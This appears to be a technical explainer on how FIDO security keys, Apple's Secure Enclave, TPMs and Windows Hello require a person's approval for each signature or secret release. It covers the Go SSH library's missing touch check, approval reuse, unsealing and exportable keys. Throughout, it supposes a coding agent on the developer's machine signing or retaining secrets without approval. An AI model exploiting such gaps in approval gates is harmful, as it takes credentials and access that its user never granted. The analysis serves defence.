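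Including the site's identity protects against phishing. Suppose a developer follows a link to a copy of GitHub's login page at another address, and the copy fetches a real challenge from GitHub and passes it to the browser. The browser won't let that page request a signature for GitHub's domain. If the page requests one for its own domain instead, the device has no matching key. Even if a signature got through, it would contain the wrong origin, and GitHub would reject it. An attacker could immediately use a password typed into the same page.

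This protection depends on the browser reporting the site's address correctly. W3C describes browsers and authenticators as enforcing it jointly, but the device receives only a domain and a hash of the client data. A program that can talk to the device without a browser could write GitHub's address into the client data itself, though somebody would still have to touch the device.

WebAuthn is also stricter than SSH about requiring a touch. A browser must request a presence check whenever it asks for a login signature, and the website must reject a signature whose presence bit is 0. In SSH, both the request and the rejection are configurable.

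### Signatures that nobody touched the device for

CTAP lets software ask for a signature without a touch by setting the `up` option to false. Browsers use this to find out whether a device holds a particular key before they prompt the user. The device returns a valid signature whose presence bit is 0.

For a key that requires only a touch, the device uses the presence bit to report whether there was a touch, and the server has to act on that report. Yubico's guide says attackers cannot use a developer's SSH keys without physical approval, even on a compromised computer. For logins with such a key, this is true only if the server checks the presence bit.

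A key created with OpenSSH's `no-touch-required` option uses the same feature. The file with the key handle also contains a flags byte, which determines whether OpenSSH tells the device to require a touch. Unless a passphrase protects the file, an agent with the developer's rights could change that byte for an ordinary key, and the device might then sign without a touch. By default, an OpenSSH server would reject a login signed this way.

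OpenSSH developer Damien Miller added the exemption on the server in November 2019, in *add a "no-touch-required" option for authorized_keys*, along with an equivalent for SSH certificates. A service that doesn't offer the exemption keeps the touch compulsory. In GitLab's *Allow authorized_keys options*, a user complains that GitLab always rejects his no-touch key because its form for adding keys has no place for the option. He wanted the option for convenience, but without it, an agent on his computer also can't log in with that key unattended.

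The device can enforce user verification more firmly than it can enforce a touch. Ribisch (2025), in *verify-required*, assumed that verification was a property of each request, so creating a key with OpenSSH's `verify-required` option would not bind later requests. Another member of the mailing list, Christian Weisgerber, pointed out that `ssh-keygen` uses a CTAP feature called credential protection. At the strictest setting, the device acts as if the key doesn't exist until the user has been verified. Credential protection has no equivalent setting for a touch.

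The server should still have its own rule, since the registered public key doesn't show how the device protects the private key. Miller added one in *support for requiring user verified FIDO keys in sshd* (2020). The OpenBSD Handbook warns that an option chosen when creating the key does not by itself set the server's policy.

The presence check is still necessary when the device requires a PIN. After the user enters the correct PIN, the device gives the computer a temporary token that authorises signing requests. Only a signature made with a touch uses up that permission, so software that holds the token may be able to get several signatures without a touch from one PIN entry, each with the verification bit at 1 and the presence bit at 0.

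### The missing check in Go's SSH library

Many SSH servers don't run OpenSSH. Developers can write their own in the programming language Go with its `golang.org/x/crypto/ssh` library, which did not check the presence bit until 2026. According to Go's *ssh*, the note that accompanies the fix, the library accepted signatures that the hardware produced without a touch.

On a server that relied on this check, an agent could have used a developer's key as often as it liked while the device was plugged in. The private key was still safe in the hardware, and the flags correctly showed that nobody had touched the device, but the server ignored them.

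The security firm NCC Group found the flaw during an audit paid for by Teleport, which sells remote-access software. OSV's *GO-2026-5019* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a publication date of 22 May 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39831* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 0.52.0 as affected and gives a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

The library now rejects such signatures by default and, like OpenSSH, allows exemptions for individual keys and certificates. It also doesn't require a touch for the issuing authority's signature on any certificate, because the issuer's presence then doesn't show whether the user is present now.

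The fix can break automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour, and their operators now have to grant the exemption explicitly. A server gets the fix only when its developers rebuild it with the new version. Users can't easily tell whether this has happened, because a normal login with a touch looks the same either way.

### When the request for a touch is invisible

A developer can knowingly approve a request only if they are notified of it. When `ssh` communicates directly with the device, it prints the line asking the user to confirm their presence. But many developers load their keys into `ssh-agent`, a helper program that makes signatures on behalf of `ssh` and is unrelated to AI agents. If the key is on a hardware security key, `ssh-agent` holds only the handle, and the device still requires a touch for each signature.

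In December 2025, Jesse Hathaway told the OpenSSH developers' mailing list that with this setup he saw no message in the terminal and the connection seemed to hang. `ssh-agent` has no way to signal to `ssh` that it is waiting for a touch. In *Confirm user presence via ssh-agent protocol?*, Miller (2025) replied that `ssh-agent` can show a notice through a separate program, which the user names in the `SSH_ASKPASS` setting. He wrote that a terminal message would not be easy to fit into `ssh-agent`, the FIDO layer or the protocol between `ssh` and `ssh-agent`.

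Without that notice, the only sign of a request may be a flashing light on the device. If a coding agent started the login in the background, the developer may not know why the light is flashing, and may touch the device just so the work can continue.

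## Do Secure Enclave, TPM and Windows Hello keys ask for a person at every signature?

Most laptops and phones contain hardware that can hold a non-exportable key, so their owners can have one without a separate security key. On Apple devices this hardware is the Secure Enclave, and on most Windows PCs it is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, keeps its keys in the TPM if there is one.

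A Secure Enclave key requires a person to be present for signing only if the app that created it set that requirement, and one of Apple's programming interfaces doesn't set it by default. A TPM can require a password before it signs, but it can't distinguish a password entered by a person from one supplied by a program. Windows Hello prompts the user whenever an application requests a signature, although Windows itself can make more than one signature after a single sign-in.

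### Creating a key in the Secure Enclave

Apple devices normally keep private keys in the keychain, an encrypted store for passwords and other secrets. To use such a key, an app must briefly copy it into memory in plain text, and anyone who compromises the app might then get the key. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* describes the alternative, the Secure Enclave, which is a hardware key manager isolated from the main processor. As with a security key, the app never handles the private key in plain text.

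An app creates a signing key as follows:

1. It makes an access control object, which sets the conditions for using the key.
2. It lists the key's attributes, including the access control object and a setting that tells the system to generate the key inside the Secure Enclave.
3. It calls `SecKeyCreateRandomKey` and receives a reference to the private key.
4. It uses the reference to get the public key, which it can register with a service.

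The Secure Enclave encrypts the private key so that only it can use the key again, and software stores the encrypted blob outside the hardware, as Quinn, an Apple support engineer, explained in *Secure Enclave Cryptokit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. A non-resident key on a security key works the same way, with the blob as the key handle. The blob goes into the keychain if the app uses Apple's older Security framework, but an app that uses the newer CryptoKit interface can store it anywhere, including in an ordinary file.

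An app cannot import an existing key into the Secure Enclave. Apple says that having no way to move plain-text keys in or out is fundamental to the design. This means nobody can have copied the key before it went into the hardware, but the developer cannot back it up either. A developer who loses the laptop has to register a new key with every service.

According to Apple's guide, the Secure Enclave is also limited to keys on the P-256 curve, which can make signatures or agree on a shared secret with another party. A developer with an Ed25519 SSH key therefore couldn't replace it with a new Ed25519 key in the Secure Enclave.

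The guide is slightly out of date on this point. P-256 is still the only elliptic curve, but Apple's *SecureEnclave* now also lists two sizes of ML-KEM, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Apple's *SecureEnclave.MLKEM768* gives iOS 26 and macOS 26 as the first versions with the smaller size. ML-KEM sets up shared secrets and cannot sign, but Apple's *init(dataRepresentation:)* documents a Secure Enclave version of ML-DSA-65, a signature algorithm also designed to resist quantum computers.

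### The flags that make an Apple device ask

The access control object has two parts. One sets when the key is available, for example only while the device is unlocked. The other is a set of flags that can require the user to do something before each use.

The example key in Apple's guide is available while the device is unlocked and has a single flag, `privateKeyUsage`. This flag permits signing but doesn't make the device prompt anyone for approval. If the developer leaves it out, the system still creates the key, but attempts to sign with it fail. A key created as in the example can sign repeatedly on an unlocked laptop without a touch, and an agent that can make the app sign could use it the same way.

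To add a gate, the developer combines `privateKeyUsage` with other flags. Apple's *SecAccessControlCreateFlags* lists them:

| Flag | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `userPresence` | A fingerprint, face or passcode |
| `biometryAny` | Any enrolled fingerprint, or Face ID |
| `biometryCurrentSet` | A fingerprint or face from the current enrolment |
| `devicePasscode` | The device's passcode |
| `watch` | A watch |
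| `applicationPassword` | A password that the app supplies |

The developer can also require all of several conditions, or any one of them.

Apple's `userPresence` flag has a misleading name by FIDO's terms, because it requires a fingerprint, a face or the passcode, which FIDO would call user verification. None of Apple's flags accepts a touch without checking who the user is. The `applicationPassword` flag has the same weakness as a PKCS #11 PIN, because a program can store the password.

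If someone else learns the passcode and adds their own fingerprint, that fingerprint also works for existing keys that use `biometryAny`. With `biometryCurrentSet`, changing the enrolled fingerprints makes the key unavailable, and the app has to create another.

Apple's pages differ on whether `biometryAny` accepts the passcode as a fallback. According to the guide, it does, but the list of flags mentions a passcode only under `userPresence` and `devicePasscode`. A developer who wants to exclude the passcode should test whether `biometryAny` accepts it.

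### What CryptoKit does by default

A developer who uses CryptoKit can create a Secure Enclave signing key in one line, without choosing any conditions. Apple's reference page for that line, *init(compactRepresentable:accessControl:authenticationContext:)*, shows that by default the set of access control flags is empty and the key is available from the first time the user unlocks the device after a restart.

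So the gate is off by default, and the key stays available after the screen locks again. This suits apps that work in the background, but it is less strict than the example in Apple's guide, where locking the device makes the key unavailable. The default also omits `privateKeyUsage`, but Quinn's test code signs with a key made this way, so CryptoKit evidently doesn't need that flag.

Operations with a private key in the macOS enclave require the operator's consent only if the app that created the key set a flag requiring it. People who know the hardware well can overlook this. In *Unlocking private key using biometric token* (2025), a message to the OpenSSH developers' list, Brian Candler wrote that a key in the enclave cannot leak and that operations with it happen only with the operator's consent. His first claim fits Apple's account of the hardware, but his second leaves out the flag.

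A server can't tell from a Secure Enclave signature whether the key required a person's approval. The signature covers only the data the app submitted, and Apple's interfaces add nothing like FIDO's presence bit. A signature from a key with `biometryCurrentSet` looks the same as one from a key with no flags, so the server has to rely on the app having created the key with the right conditions.

### What the Secure Enclave enforces

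Suppose an app wants to sign with a key that requires a fingerprint. Apple's *Streamline local authorization flows*, a 2022 talk by the engineer Felix Acero, goes through the steps:

1. The app asks the system to sign some data.
2. The system checks that the app has access to the key.
3. It looks up what the key requires for signing.
4. It shows the prompt and takes the user through the fingerprint check.
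5. If everything the key requires has been met, the app receives the signature.

The most important parts of this check happen in hardware. According to Apple's *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID*, the Secure Enclave compares the finger with the stored fingerprints and returns only a pass or a fail. The Secure Enclave also evaluates the access control conditions, according to Apple's platform security guide, and authorises the use of a key before performing the operation, according to Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID*. Malware that takes over the app, or even much of the operating system, should therefore not be able to turn a failed match into a signature.

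The operating system controls which app may use which key. For keys in the keychain, a system process called `securityd` checks the app's entitlements, which are permissions attached to its code signature. Only apps from the same developer can share a keychain item.

This protection doesn't extend to a CryptoKit key that the app stores elsewhere. In Quinn's thread, another developer reported that a second process could sign and decrypt with a key if it had the key's encrypted blob, even if the process was unsigned or came from a different developer. Quinn had believed that the system tied each key to its app, but he withdrew that answer after his own test on iOS 26.4.2, in which a second app loaded the first app's key. The second app only checked a signature with the key's public half, so the evidence for signing comes from the other developer.

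If a Mac app saves such a blob in a file and leaves the flags at their default, an agent that can read the file could probably sign with the key on that Mac at any time. The blob would be useless on another machine. If the key had a fingerprint flag, the agent's attempt to sign should still trigger a prompt, because the Secure Enclave checks that condition whichever program makes the request.

The operating system also shows the prompt, which names the app. The app writes the explanation underneath, and these interfaces don't tie that explanation to the data the app wants signed. Apple protects Face ID payments more strongly. The user first double-clicks a side button that connects directly to the Secure Enclave, so a malicious process can't easily forge the gesture. Apple's list of flags has no equivalent for app developers.

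### How long one approval lasts on an Apple device

There are two ways for an app to avoid asking again, and they have very different limits.

The first lets a recent unlock of the device count as the approval. An app can set `touchIDAuthenticationAllowableReuseDuration` to a number of seconds, up to five minutes. If the user unlocked the device with Touch ID within that time, the system doesn't prompt for another fingerprint. The default is zero. Apple's example uses ten seconds, to save the user from touching the sensor twice in a row.

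Only an unlock of the device counts. A fingerprint that the user gave a minute ago to approve some other keychain item does not.

The second way is to keep the approval itself. Apple represents an approval as an object called an `LAContext`. By default, the keychain can create a new one each time it needs to check the user. An app can instead create one, have the user approve it, and attach it to the reference for the private key. Acero explained that the app can then sign repeatedly without further prompts until something invalidates the context. He gave no time limit. Apple's *LAContext* lists a function that invalidates the context, but the app has to call it.

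The five-minute maximum therefore doesn't limit how long an app can sign after one fingerprint. In *LAContext and its usage in context of Local Authentication*, a developer complained that Apple's documentation hardly describes this behaviour and asked how long an approved context lasts. Quinn moved the discussion to another thread without answering there. The same developer wrote that the five-minute setting did not seem to work on either iOS or macOS, and found a comment in Apple's sample code warning that with a reused context, the next check succeeds without testing the user's biometrics.

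Apple added a simpler interface in iOS 16 and macOS 13, in which an app asks the user to authorise a "right". Each right that the app saves has its own Secure Enclave key. Once the user has authorised the right, the app can use the key until the app withdraws the authorisation or discards the object representing the right, so the app again decides how long the session lasts.

A helper program might sign SSH logins with a Secure Enclave key whose flags require a fingerprint. If the helper uses a fresh context for each login and leaves the reuse setting at zero, an agent that logs in to ten servers triggers ten prompts. If the helper keeps using the context from the first login, the other nine go through without a prompt. The key, its flags and the first prompt are the same in both cases, so the developer who touches the sensor can't tell whether they are approving one login or all ten.

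### Passwords and policies in a TPM

A TPM is either a separate chip or a protected part of another one. Programs send it commands, and it can generate keys, sign with them and record which software the computer started. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry group behind the standard, describes the design in *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019).

Whoever creates a TPM key can give it an authorisation value, which is in effect a password. A program that wants a signature can send the value with the command. It can instead prove that it knows the value by using it to calculate a keyed hash of the command and some fresh random numbers. Each signing command needs authorisation, but a program that knows the value can provide it itself every time.

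The value can also be empty, in which case any program that can load the key and send commands to the TPM can sign with it. Operating systems restrict which programs can access the TPM, but a program running as the key's owner often has permission.

The alternative to a single password is a policy, a list of conditions that a program must meet. The TPM stores the list with the key as one hash, and checks it as follows:

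1. The program opens a policy session, whose own hash starts as all zeros.
2. For each condition, the program sends a policy command. The TPM adds the condition to the session's hash, and tests it either immediately or when the program uses the key.
3. The program requests a signature and refers to the session.
4. The TPM signs only if the session's hash equals the one stored with the key.
5. It then resets the session, so the program must go through the conditions again for another signature.

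For most conditions, the hash changes according to

*P*ᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ ‖ *a*ᵢ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the session's hash after condition *i*, H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the code of the policy command, *a*ᵢ holds the details of the condition, and ‖ joins values end to end.

Suppose a key can be used only if the computer started with particular software and the program knows the key's authorisation value. The stored hash, *P*₂, covers both conditions. If an agent proves only the first, its session's hash is *P*₁, which doesn't match *P*₂, so the TPM returns an error.

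The creator can choose from conditions like these:

| Policy command | Condition |
|---|---|
| `TPM2_PolicyPCR` | The recorded startup software matches an expected value |
| `TPM2_PolicyAuthValue` | The program knows the key's authorisation value |
| `TPM2_PolicySecret` | The program knows the authorisation value of another object in the TPM |
| `TPM2_PolicyCounterTimer` | The TPM's clock or a related counter meets a limit |
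| `TPM2_PolicySigned` | The holder of another private key has signed an approval |

The startup condition helps against a thief who boots the laptop from a USB stick, because the recorded software will differ, but it does nothing against an agent running on a laptop that started normally.

The creator also has to switch off the `userWithAuth` attribute. While it is on, the authorisation value alone is enough for a signature, even if the policy requires more. If that value is empty, the policy does not protect the key in ordinary use.

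### A TPM has no button

The TPM has no command that reads a fingerprint or waits for a touch before signing with an ordinary key. It only checks that the authorisation value is correct, so a stored value works as well as one a person has just typed.

The TPM standard includes a physical presence check, mainly for commands that manage the TPM itself, such as clearing it. According to the revision history of the Trusted Computing Group's document, each platform has its own way of setting up the list of commands that require the check. On a PC, the firmware usually prompts someone to confirm a change at startup, so the check doesn't cover signatures made later, while the computer is in use.

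An outside device can add a check for the user through `TPM2_PolicySigned`. A fingerprint reader or smart card with its own private key could sign an approval after checking the user, and the TPM would verify that signature before using the key. If the approval covers a fresh random number from the TPM, it works only in the current policy session. If it also covers a hash of the exact signing command, it allows only one signature on one particular piece of data. FIDO doesn't offer that last restriction for an SSH login, where the touch approves whatever data the computer sends next.

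An approval can also carry an expiry time, and the TPM can issue a ticket that lets the program reuse the approval until then. A laptop's TPM doesn't come with the reader, its key or the software that connects them, so someone has to provide these.

A program that opens a session bound to a key needs the key's authorisation value, such as a password, only at the start. It can then discard the value and keep authorising commands through the session, so a person who types the password may be approving one signature or several thousand.

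The TPM counts wrong authorisation values and locks after too many, unless the key's creator exempted the key. This protects a short PIN against guessing by a thief, but it doesn't stop a program that already has the PIN from using the key.

### Keys that stay in one TPM

A separate set of attributes determines whether the private key can move. A TPM has little storage, so it normally encrypts each new key under a parent key and gives the result to software to store. The parent may be encrypted under another parent, and so on up to a key that the TPM derives from an internal secret.

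The `fixedTPM` attribute ties a key to the TPM that created it, and `fixedParent` prevents the TPM from encrypting it under a different parent. If both are off, a program that satisfies the key's duplication policy can have the TPM encrypt the key for a new parent. That parent could be in another TPM, or ordinary software could hold its private key and use it to decrypt the original key.

Unlike the Secure Enclave, a TPM can import a private key, but an imported key can't have the `fixedTPM` attribute set. If a signing key has `fixedTPM` set, the TPM generated it, so the attribute gives the same assurance as the Secure Enclave's ban on imports.

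A TPM can prove these settings to others by signing a statement about the key with another of its keys. The statement identifies the key by a hash that covers its attributes and policy. A service could therefore require a key with `fixedTPM` and a policy that it recognises. The statement wouldn't show whether the authorisation value is empty or whether the owner saved it in a file.

The `fixedTPM` attribute ties a key to one TPM but doesn't determine whether using the key needs approval. A key with `fixedTPM` set and an empty authorisation value is very hard to steal, but any program with access to it can use it without prompting anyone.

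### What Windows Hello adds to the TPM

Windows Hello adds the check on the person that the TPM lacks. When a user registers with an application, Windows creates a key pair for that user on that device. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello*, the TPM generates and protects the private key, or Windows does so in software if the computer has no TPM.

To log in to the application's service later:

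1. The service sends the application a challenge.
2. The application opens the key by name with `KeyCredentialManager.OpenAsync`, which returns a handle.
3. It passes the challenge to `RequestSignAsync`.
4. Windows asks the user for a PIN, a fingerprint or a face.
5. If the answer is right, Windows has the TPM sign the challenge.
6. The application receives the signature and sends it to the service, which checks it with the public key.

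Microsoft promises that access through these interfaces will "require explicit validation through a user gesture" and that the application never gets the private key. This check is on by default, whereas in CryptoKit the developer has to set a flag to turn it on.

According to the documentation, people sometimes call this step "releasing the key", but no application receives the key, so the phrase here means approving each use of it. Windows Hello has also released stored secrets. *Configure Windows Hello for Business in Microsoft Entra ID* (2023), a guide from the US General Services Administration, quotes a Microsoft description in which the consumer version stores the user's name and password and releases them after a successful check. In that description, only Windows Hello for Business, the version for organisations, uses key pairs. The newer developer documentation describes key pairs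 for Windows Hello generally. Users can't tell from the prompt whether they are approving the release of a secret or the use of a key.

The TPM and Windows share the enforcement. The TPM holds the key, checks the authorisation that Windows gives it, and locks after too many wrong PINs. Windows shows the prompt and controls when it requests a signature from the TPM. Windows also arranges the face or fingerprint check, which the TPM can't do. Some PCs use Enhanced Sign-in Security to isolate this check from the rest of the operating system. PCs without it depend more on ordinary operating system software than Apple devices do, because Apple's Secure Enclave both matches the fingerprint and uses the key.

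If Windows protects the key in software, an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to copy it. A service can ask for an attestation that the key is in a TPM if the computer has version 2.0. Microsoft suggests a bank could limit the size of transfers for customers without one. GSA's recommended settings require a TPM. Its guide, revised in August 2026, allows hardware TPMs at the highest of three US government assurance levels if they meet further conditions. Software TPMs reach only the middle level.

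Windows has another interface, `UserConsentVerifier`, that produces the same kind of prompt without using a key. The application calls it to verify the user and receives only a result such as "verified". Microsoft's example is a banking app that checks the user before it sends a transfer. The bank's server gets no signature, and a modified app could send the transfer without prompting the user. For the server to be able to check the approval, the developer has to use the signing interface.

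### One Windows sign-in, two signatures

Windows doesn't hold itself to one gesture per signature. Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business authentication* describes what happens on a company PC that belongs both to Active Directory, the company's own directory of users, and to Microsoft Entra ID, the equivalent in Microsoft's cloud. In the arrangement where both accept the user's Windows Hello key, signing in works like this:

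1. The user gives a PIN, fingerprint or face at the lock screen.
2. Windows passes what it has collected to `lsass`, the process that handles logins.
3. Windows signs a login request with the user's private key and sends it to the company's server.
4. While the desktop loads, `lsass` passes the collected credentials to the component that handles cloud logins.
5. That component signs a challenge from Microsoft Entra ID with the user's private key.

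The private key makes two signatures and Microsoft's account has only one gesture, at the lock screen.

On a PC joined only to Entra ID, the second signature can come much later. The user first signs in to the cloud. Windows signs a login request for the company's own server when the user later opens something that needs it, such as a shared folder. Microsoft lists no new gesture at this point either, so a PIN entered at 9 a.m. would apparently still be enough to open the folder at 3 p.m. The page gives no maximum for how long the approval remains usable.

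This is sensible for a login system, because few people would accept a second prompt before the desktop appears. But it means that the promise of a gesture applies only when the key is used through the interface that applications use. Security researchers have found that a Windows Hello key could sign from a logged-in session without a new gesture.

Windows rarely uses the key after sign-in, because Entra ID and the company's server each return a credential that `lsass` keeps and uses for later requests. As with an open SSH connection, requiring approval for each use of the key doesn't limit what programs do with the access that the first signature obtained.

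### The platforms side by side

For comparison, the table includes a FIDO security key with its default settings.

| | FIDO security key | Secure Enclave | TPM | Windows Hello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can software export the private key?** | Not in usable form | Not in usable form | Not if `fixedTPM` is on | No if a TPM holds it; less certain if software does |
| **Gate available** | Touch, with PIN or fingerprint as an option | Fingerprint, face or passcode | Password or policy, but no check of its own for a person | Fingerprint, face or PIN |
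| **Gate on by default** | Yes | No in CryptoKit; the developer must add a flag in the Security framework | No; the authorisation value can be empty | Yes, for applications that use the signing interface |
| **Who enforces it** | The device records the touch and the server checks the record | The Secure Enclave checks the user and the conditions; the operating system controls access to keychain items | The TPM checks the password or policy; other software must check for a person | Windows checks the user; the TPM checks the authorisation from Windows |
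| **Reuse window** | None for a touch | Up to five minutes after a Touch ID unlock if the app allows it; no stated limit if the app keeps an approved context | No fixed limit for a stored password or a bound session; a ticket lasts until it expires | Windows prompts at each application request; no stated limit for Windows' own logins |

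## When does secure hardware hand out a secret after all?

Secure hardware releases a secret when software requests an operation whose result is a secret. A TPM can sign a login request with a key that it won't output, then return an API key in plain text in response to the next command. The Secure Enclave and FIDO security keys can also do both. A product that advertises "hardware protection" may therefore require approval either to release a secret or for each use of a key.

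### Unsealing and signing on the same TPM

Besides holding keys, a TPM can encrypt a small piece of data so that only that TPM can decrypt it. This is called sealing, and getting the data back is called unsealing. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_unseal(1)*, the manual for one of a set of TPM commands, gives an example:

1. The user records which software the computer started with and makes a policy from it.
2. The user passes the word `secret` to `tpm2_create`, which seals it under that policy and writes the encrypted result to files.
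3. Later, the user runs `tpm2_unseal`.
4. If the startup software still matches, the TPM returns the word.

The manual describes the data as returned "in clear", and the command prints it to the terminal unless the user names a file. When an agent runs the command, the secret ends up in its transcript, as it does after `op read`.

The signing command, by contrast, takes a message and a reference to a key and writes a signature to a file, according to Debian's *tpm2_sign(1)*. It has no option to output the key.

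The TPM separates releasing a secret from using a key by giving each object a type. In the Trusted Computing Group's published code from October 2014, the unseal command accepts only data objects and returns an error for anything else, so an agent can't extract a signing key by passing it to `tpm2_unseal`.

But a TPM can seal any data that is small enough, including the text of a private key. A developer who seals an existing SSH key has release gating, because software must unseal the key to log in. If the developer instead generates the key in the TPM, the TPM can make the signatures. Developers could reasonably call either setup a TPM-backed SSH key.

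Unsealing exists because some software needs the secret itself. Disk encryption is a common use. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt gigabytes of data, so the main processor has to do it, and the operating system therefore needs the disk key in memory.

In the example above, the TPM checks only the startup software, so no person takes part. The user can add a password, but it controls only when the TPM releases the data, not what happens to the data afterwards.

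*TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM*, a post by the software company wolfSSL, describes another method, which stores the secret in the TPM's own memory instead of an encrypted file. wolfSSL claims that the secret "stays entirely inside the TPM hardware", but this is true only until someone uses the `-read` command listed in the same post.

### What an app gets from the keychain

Apple's example for protecting a password with Touch ID uses the same `userPresence` flag that can guard a Secure Enclave key. After a successful check, the keychain returns the password to the app.

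*MASTG-DEMO-0046*, a demonstration from the security non-profit OWASP, uses a small iOS app that stores a token behind a biometric check. The app reads the token back with the function `SecItemCopyMatching` and displays its text on the screen.

Software uses the same function to find a private key in the Secure Enclave. OWASP's app sets `kSecReturnData` and gets the token. To sign with a Secure Enclave key, an app instead sets `kSecReturnRef`, gets a reference to the key, and passes that reference to a signing function. The user may see the same kind of fingerprint prompt in both cases.

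OWASP marks its own sample as a failure only because the app uses `biometryAny` instead of the stricter `biometryCurrentSet`. Even with the stricter flag, the app would still receive the token as text.

Apple's example also limits the password to "this device only". The keychain then keeps the item out of iCloud and doesn't restore it from a backup to a new device. This limit applies only to the keychain's copy, so once the app has the password, it can send it anywhere.

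### A touch that returns 32 bytes

FIDO security keys are best known for signatures, but many also support a feature called `hmac-secret`, which lets software retrieve a secret for encrypting data. The FIDO Alliance specifies it as follows:

1. When software creates a credential, the device generates two random 32-byte values and keeps them. It uses one for requests where it verifies the user and the other for requests where it doesn't.
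2. To get a secret, the software sends the device a 32-byte value called a salt.
3. The device waits for the user's approval, usually a touch.
4. It calculates the output and returns it.

The calculation is

output = HMAC-SHA-256(*R*, salt)

where *R* is whichever of the two random values applies. HMAC-SHA-256 is a hash that depends on a secret key, in this case *R*. The same salt always gives the same output, but someone who knows a salt and its output can't work out *R* or the output for a different salt.

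Suppose a program uses one of these outputs to encrypt a file of API keys. To open the file, the program sends the same salt again, and the developer touches the device. An agent that saves the 32-byte output can open that file from then on without the device, but not files encrypted with outputs from other salts.

The device enforces the touch requirement more strictly for `hmac-secret`, which releases a secret, than for signatures. If software asks for an `hmac-secret` output without a touch, the device returns an error.

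The web version is called PRF (pseudo-random function). According to W3C, a website can supply an input of any length and receive 32 bytes, which it could use as a key to encrypt the user's data. The browser first hashes the input together with the text "WebAuthn PRF", so a website can't request the outputs that other software on the computer uses. A local program that communicates directly with the device could calculate the same hash, so the hashing restricts websites but not an agent's own tools.

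PRF also requires user verification when it runs on top of `hmac-secret`, so a touch alone isn't enough.

W3C suggests changing the encryption key regularly. A page can send two inputs in one request, decrypt the data with the first output, and encrypt it again with the second. The old output then can't decrypt the new version. This protects data that changes, such as notes, but if the data includes API keys, an agent that opened the old version already has them.

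PRF output can also reach the website's server by accident. The browser's standard way of turning a login response into text includes any PRF results, and W3C warns developers to remove them if the key is meant to stay on the user's device. *Forbid authenticator data from containing cleartext PRF outputs*, a change to the standard by emlun, prevents another leak by barring unencrypted outputs from the device's signed data, which normally goes to the server.

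A security key feature called `credBlob` also lets a service store a small piece of data with a credential and read it back at login. The FIDO Alliance requires user verification if the data is sensitive, but the software still receives all of it.

### Decrypting a file with a key that stays inside

Suppose a developer keeps 30 API keys in one file and encrypts it so that only a private key in the Secure Enclave can decrypt it. The private key can't be exported, and each use requires a fingerprint. An agent runs the decryption command, the developer touches the sensor, and the agent receives the decrypted file with all 30 API keys.

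Each use of the decryption key needed approval, but the operation returned 30 API keys. Because these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, approving the decryption meant approving their release.

According to Apple's guide to the Secure Enclave, which covers encryption as well as signing, an app receives only the output of each operation. That is reassuring for signing, but the output of decryption is the data the user wanted to protect.

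TPM software has long worked this way. ManKier's *Tspi_Data_Unseal man page* documents a function from an older set of TPM tools. The function decrypts data with a key that cannot move to another TPM, then gives the calling program the plain text in a buffer.

If the developer kept each API key in a separate encrypted file, each touch would release one key instead of 30, but the agent could still keep every key released.

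### The exportable option on a Mac

Whether a key can leave the hardware also depends on how it was created. *Native Secure Enclave backed ssh keys on MacOS* (arianvp, November 2025) describes how macOS Tahoe can create SSH keys that use the Secure Enclave without extra software. The user runs `sc_auth` and chooses a key type. Keys of type `p-256-ne` can't be exported, but keys of type `p-256` can.

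According to the *sc_auth* manual page, the Secure Enclave protects a non-exportable key directly, while an exportable key is encrypted with an algorithm that relies on a separate Secure Enclave key.

The Secure Enclave cannot import existing keys, but `sc_auth` can import an exportable key on another Mac. An exportable key is therefore presumably an ordinary key stored in encrypted form. If so, software probably has to hold the decrypted key in memory briefly to sign with it.

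The command `sc_auth export-ctk-identity` writes the private key to a file. Whoever runs it chooses the password that encrypts the file, so the password doesn't protect the key from them.

The user can create either type of key with or without Touch ID. In a comment on the guide, maxgoedjen, who publishes a similar tool, Secretive, warned that nothing seemed to stop any app from running the export command. He considered an exportable key roughly as safe as one stored on disk, especially without Touch ID.

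With Touch ID, exporting the key takes only one fingerprint scan. Someone who uses the key several times a day is accustomed to touching the sensor for it. If malware tricks them into one extra touch, it gets one unintended signature from a non-exportable key, but it can take an exportable key and sign with it on another computer indefinitely.

People choose exportable keys because they want a backup. A safer alternative is to create a separate non-exportable key on each device and register them all. arianvp keeps a certificate authority key on a YubiKey and uses it to sign each device's key. The servers trust the authority, so adding a laptop doesn't require changing every server.

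A server can't easily tell the two types apart. Commenters' examples show that macOS presents both to OpenSSH as security keys. When one commenter asked whether anyone could tell from a public key that its private key was in a Secure Enclave, arianvp answered that Apple doesn't offer that kind of attestation to the public. He later mentioned an exception for certificate keys on devices that an organisation manages.

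Another commenter, bazuchan, created a `p-256-ne` key in a virtual machine and could use it normally. He found suggestions online that the virtual machine emulates the Secure Enclave, but had no way to check where the key was stored. The "non-exportable" label alone doesn't prove that a key is in hardware.

### Keys that began as a file

Copies of a key can also exist outside the hardware if they were made before the key was loaded into it. In an example from Debian's manual for the TPM signing command, the user generates a private key with OpenSSL, an ordinary software library, and saves it as `private.ecc.pem`. The user then loads that file into the TPM, which signs a message with the key.

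Importing a key file into a TPM leaves the original file on the disk, even though the TPM itself won't output the key. An agent that can read the file can sign with it in software, bypassing the TPM and any approval it requires. Deleting the file helps only if no copy exists in a backup, in a Git repository or on an old laptop. Importing a key on a Mac with `sc_auth` also leaves the original archive in place.

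Users rarely have a good reason to accept this risk for a signing key, because they can generate a new key in the hardware, register its public half and remove the old key from every service.

### Flaws that exposed keys

Hardware can also release a key because of a mistake in its design. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (3 September 2024) describes a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. The flaw affects the YubiKey 5 and Security Key series with firmware before 5.7.0, and the YubiHSM 2, a device for servers, with firmware before 2.4.0. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* reports the same flaw in its iShield Key 1 with firmware before 3.35.0.

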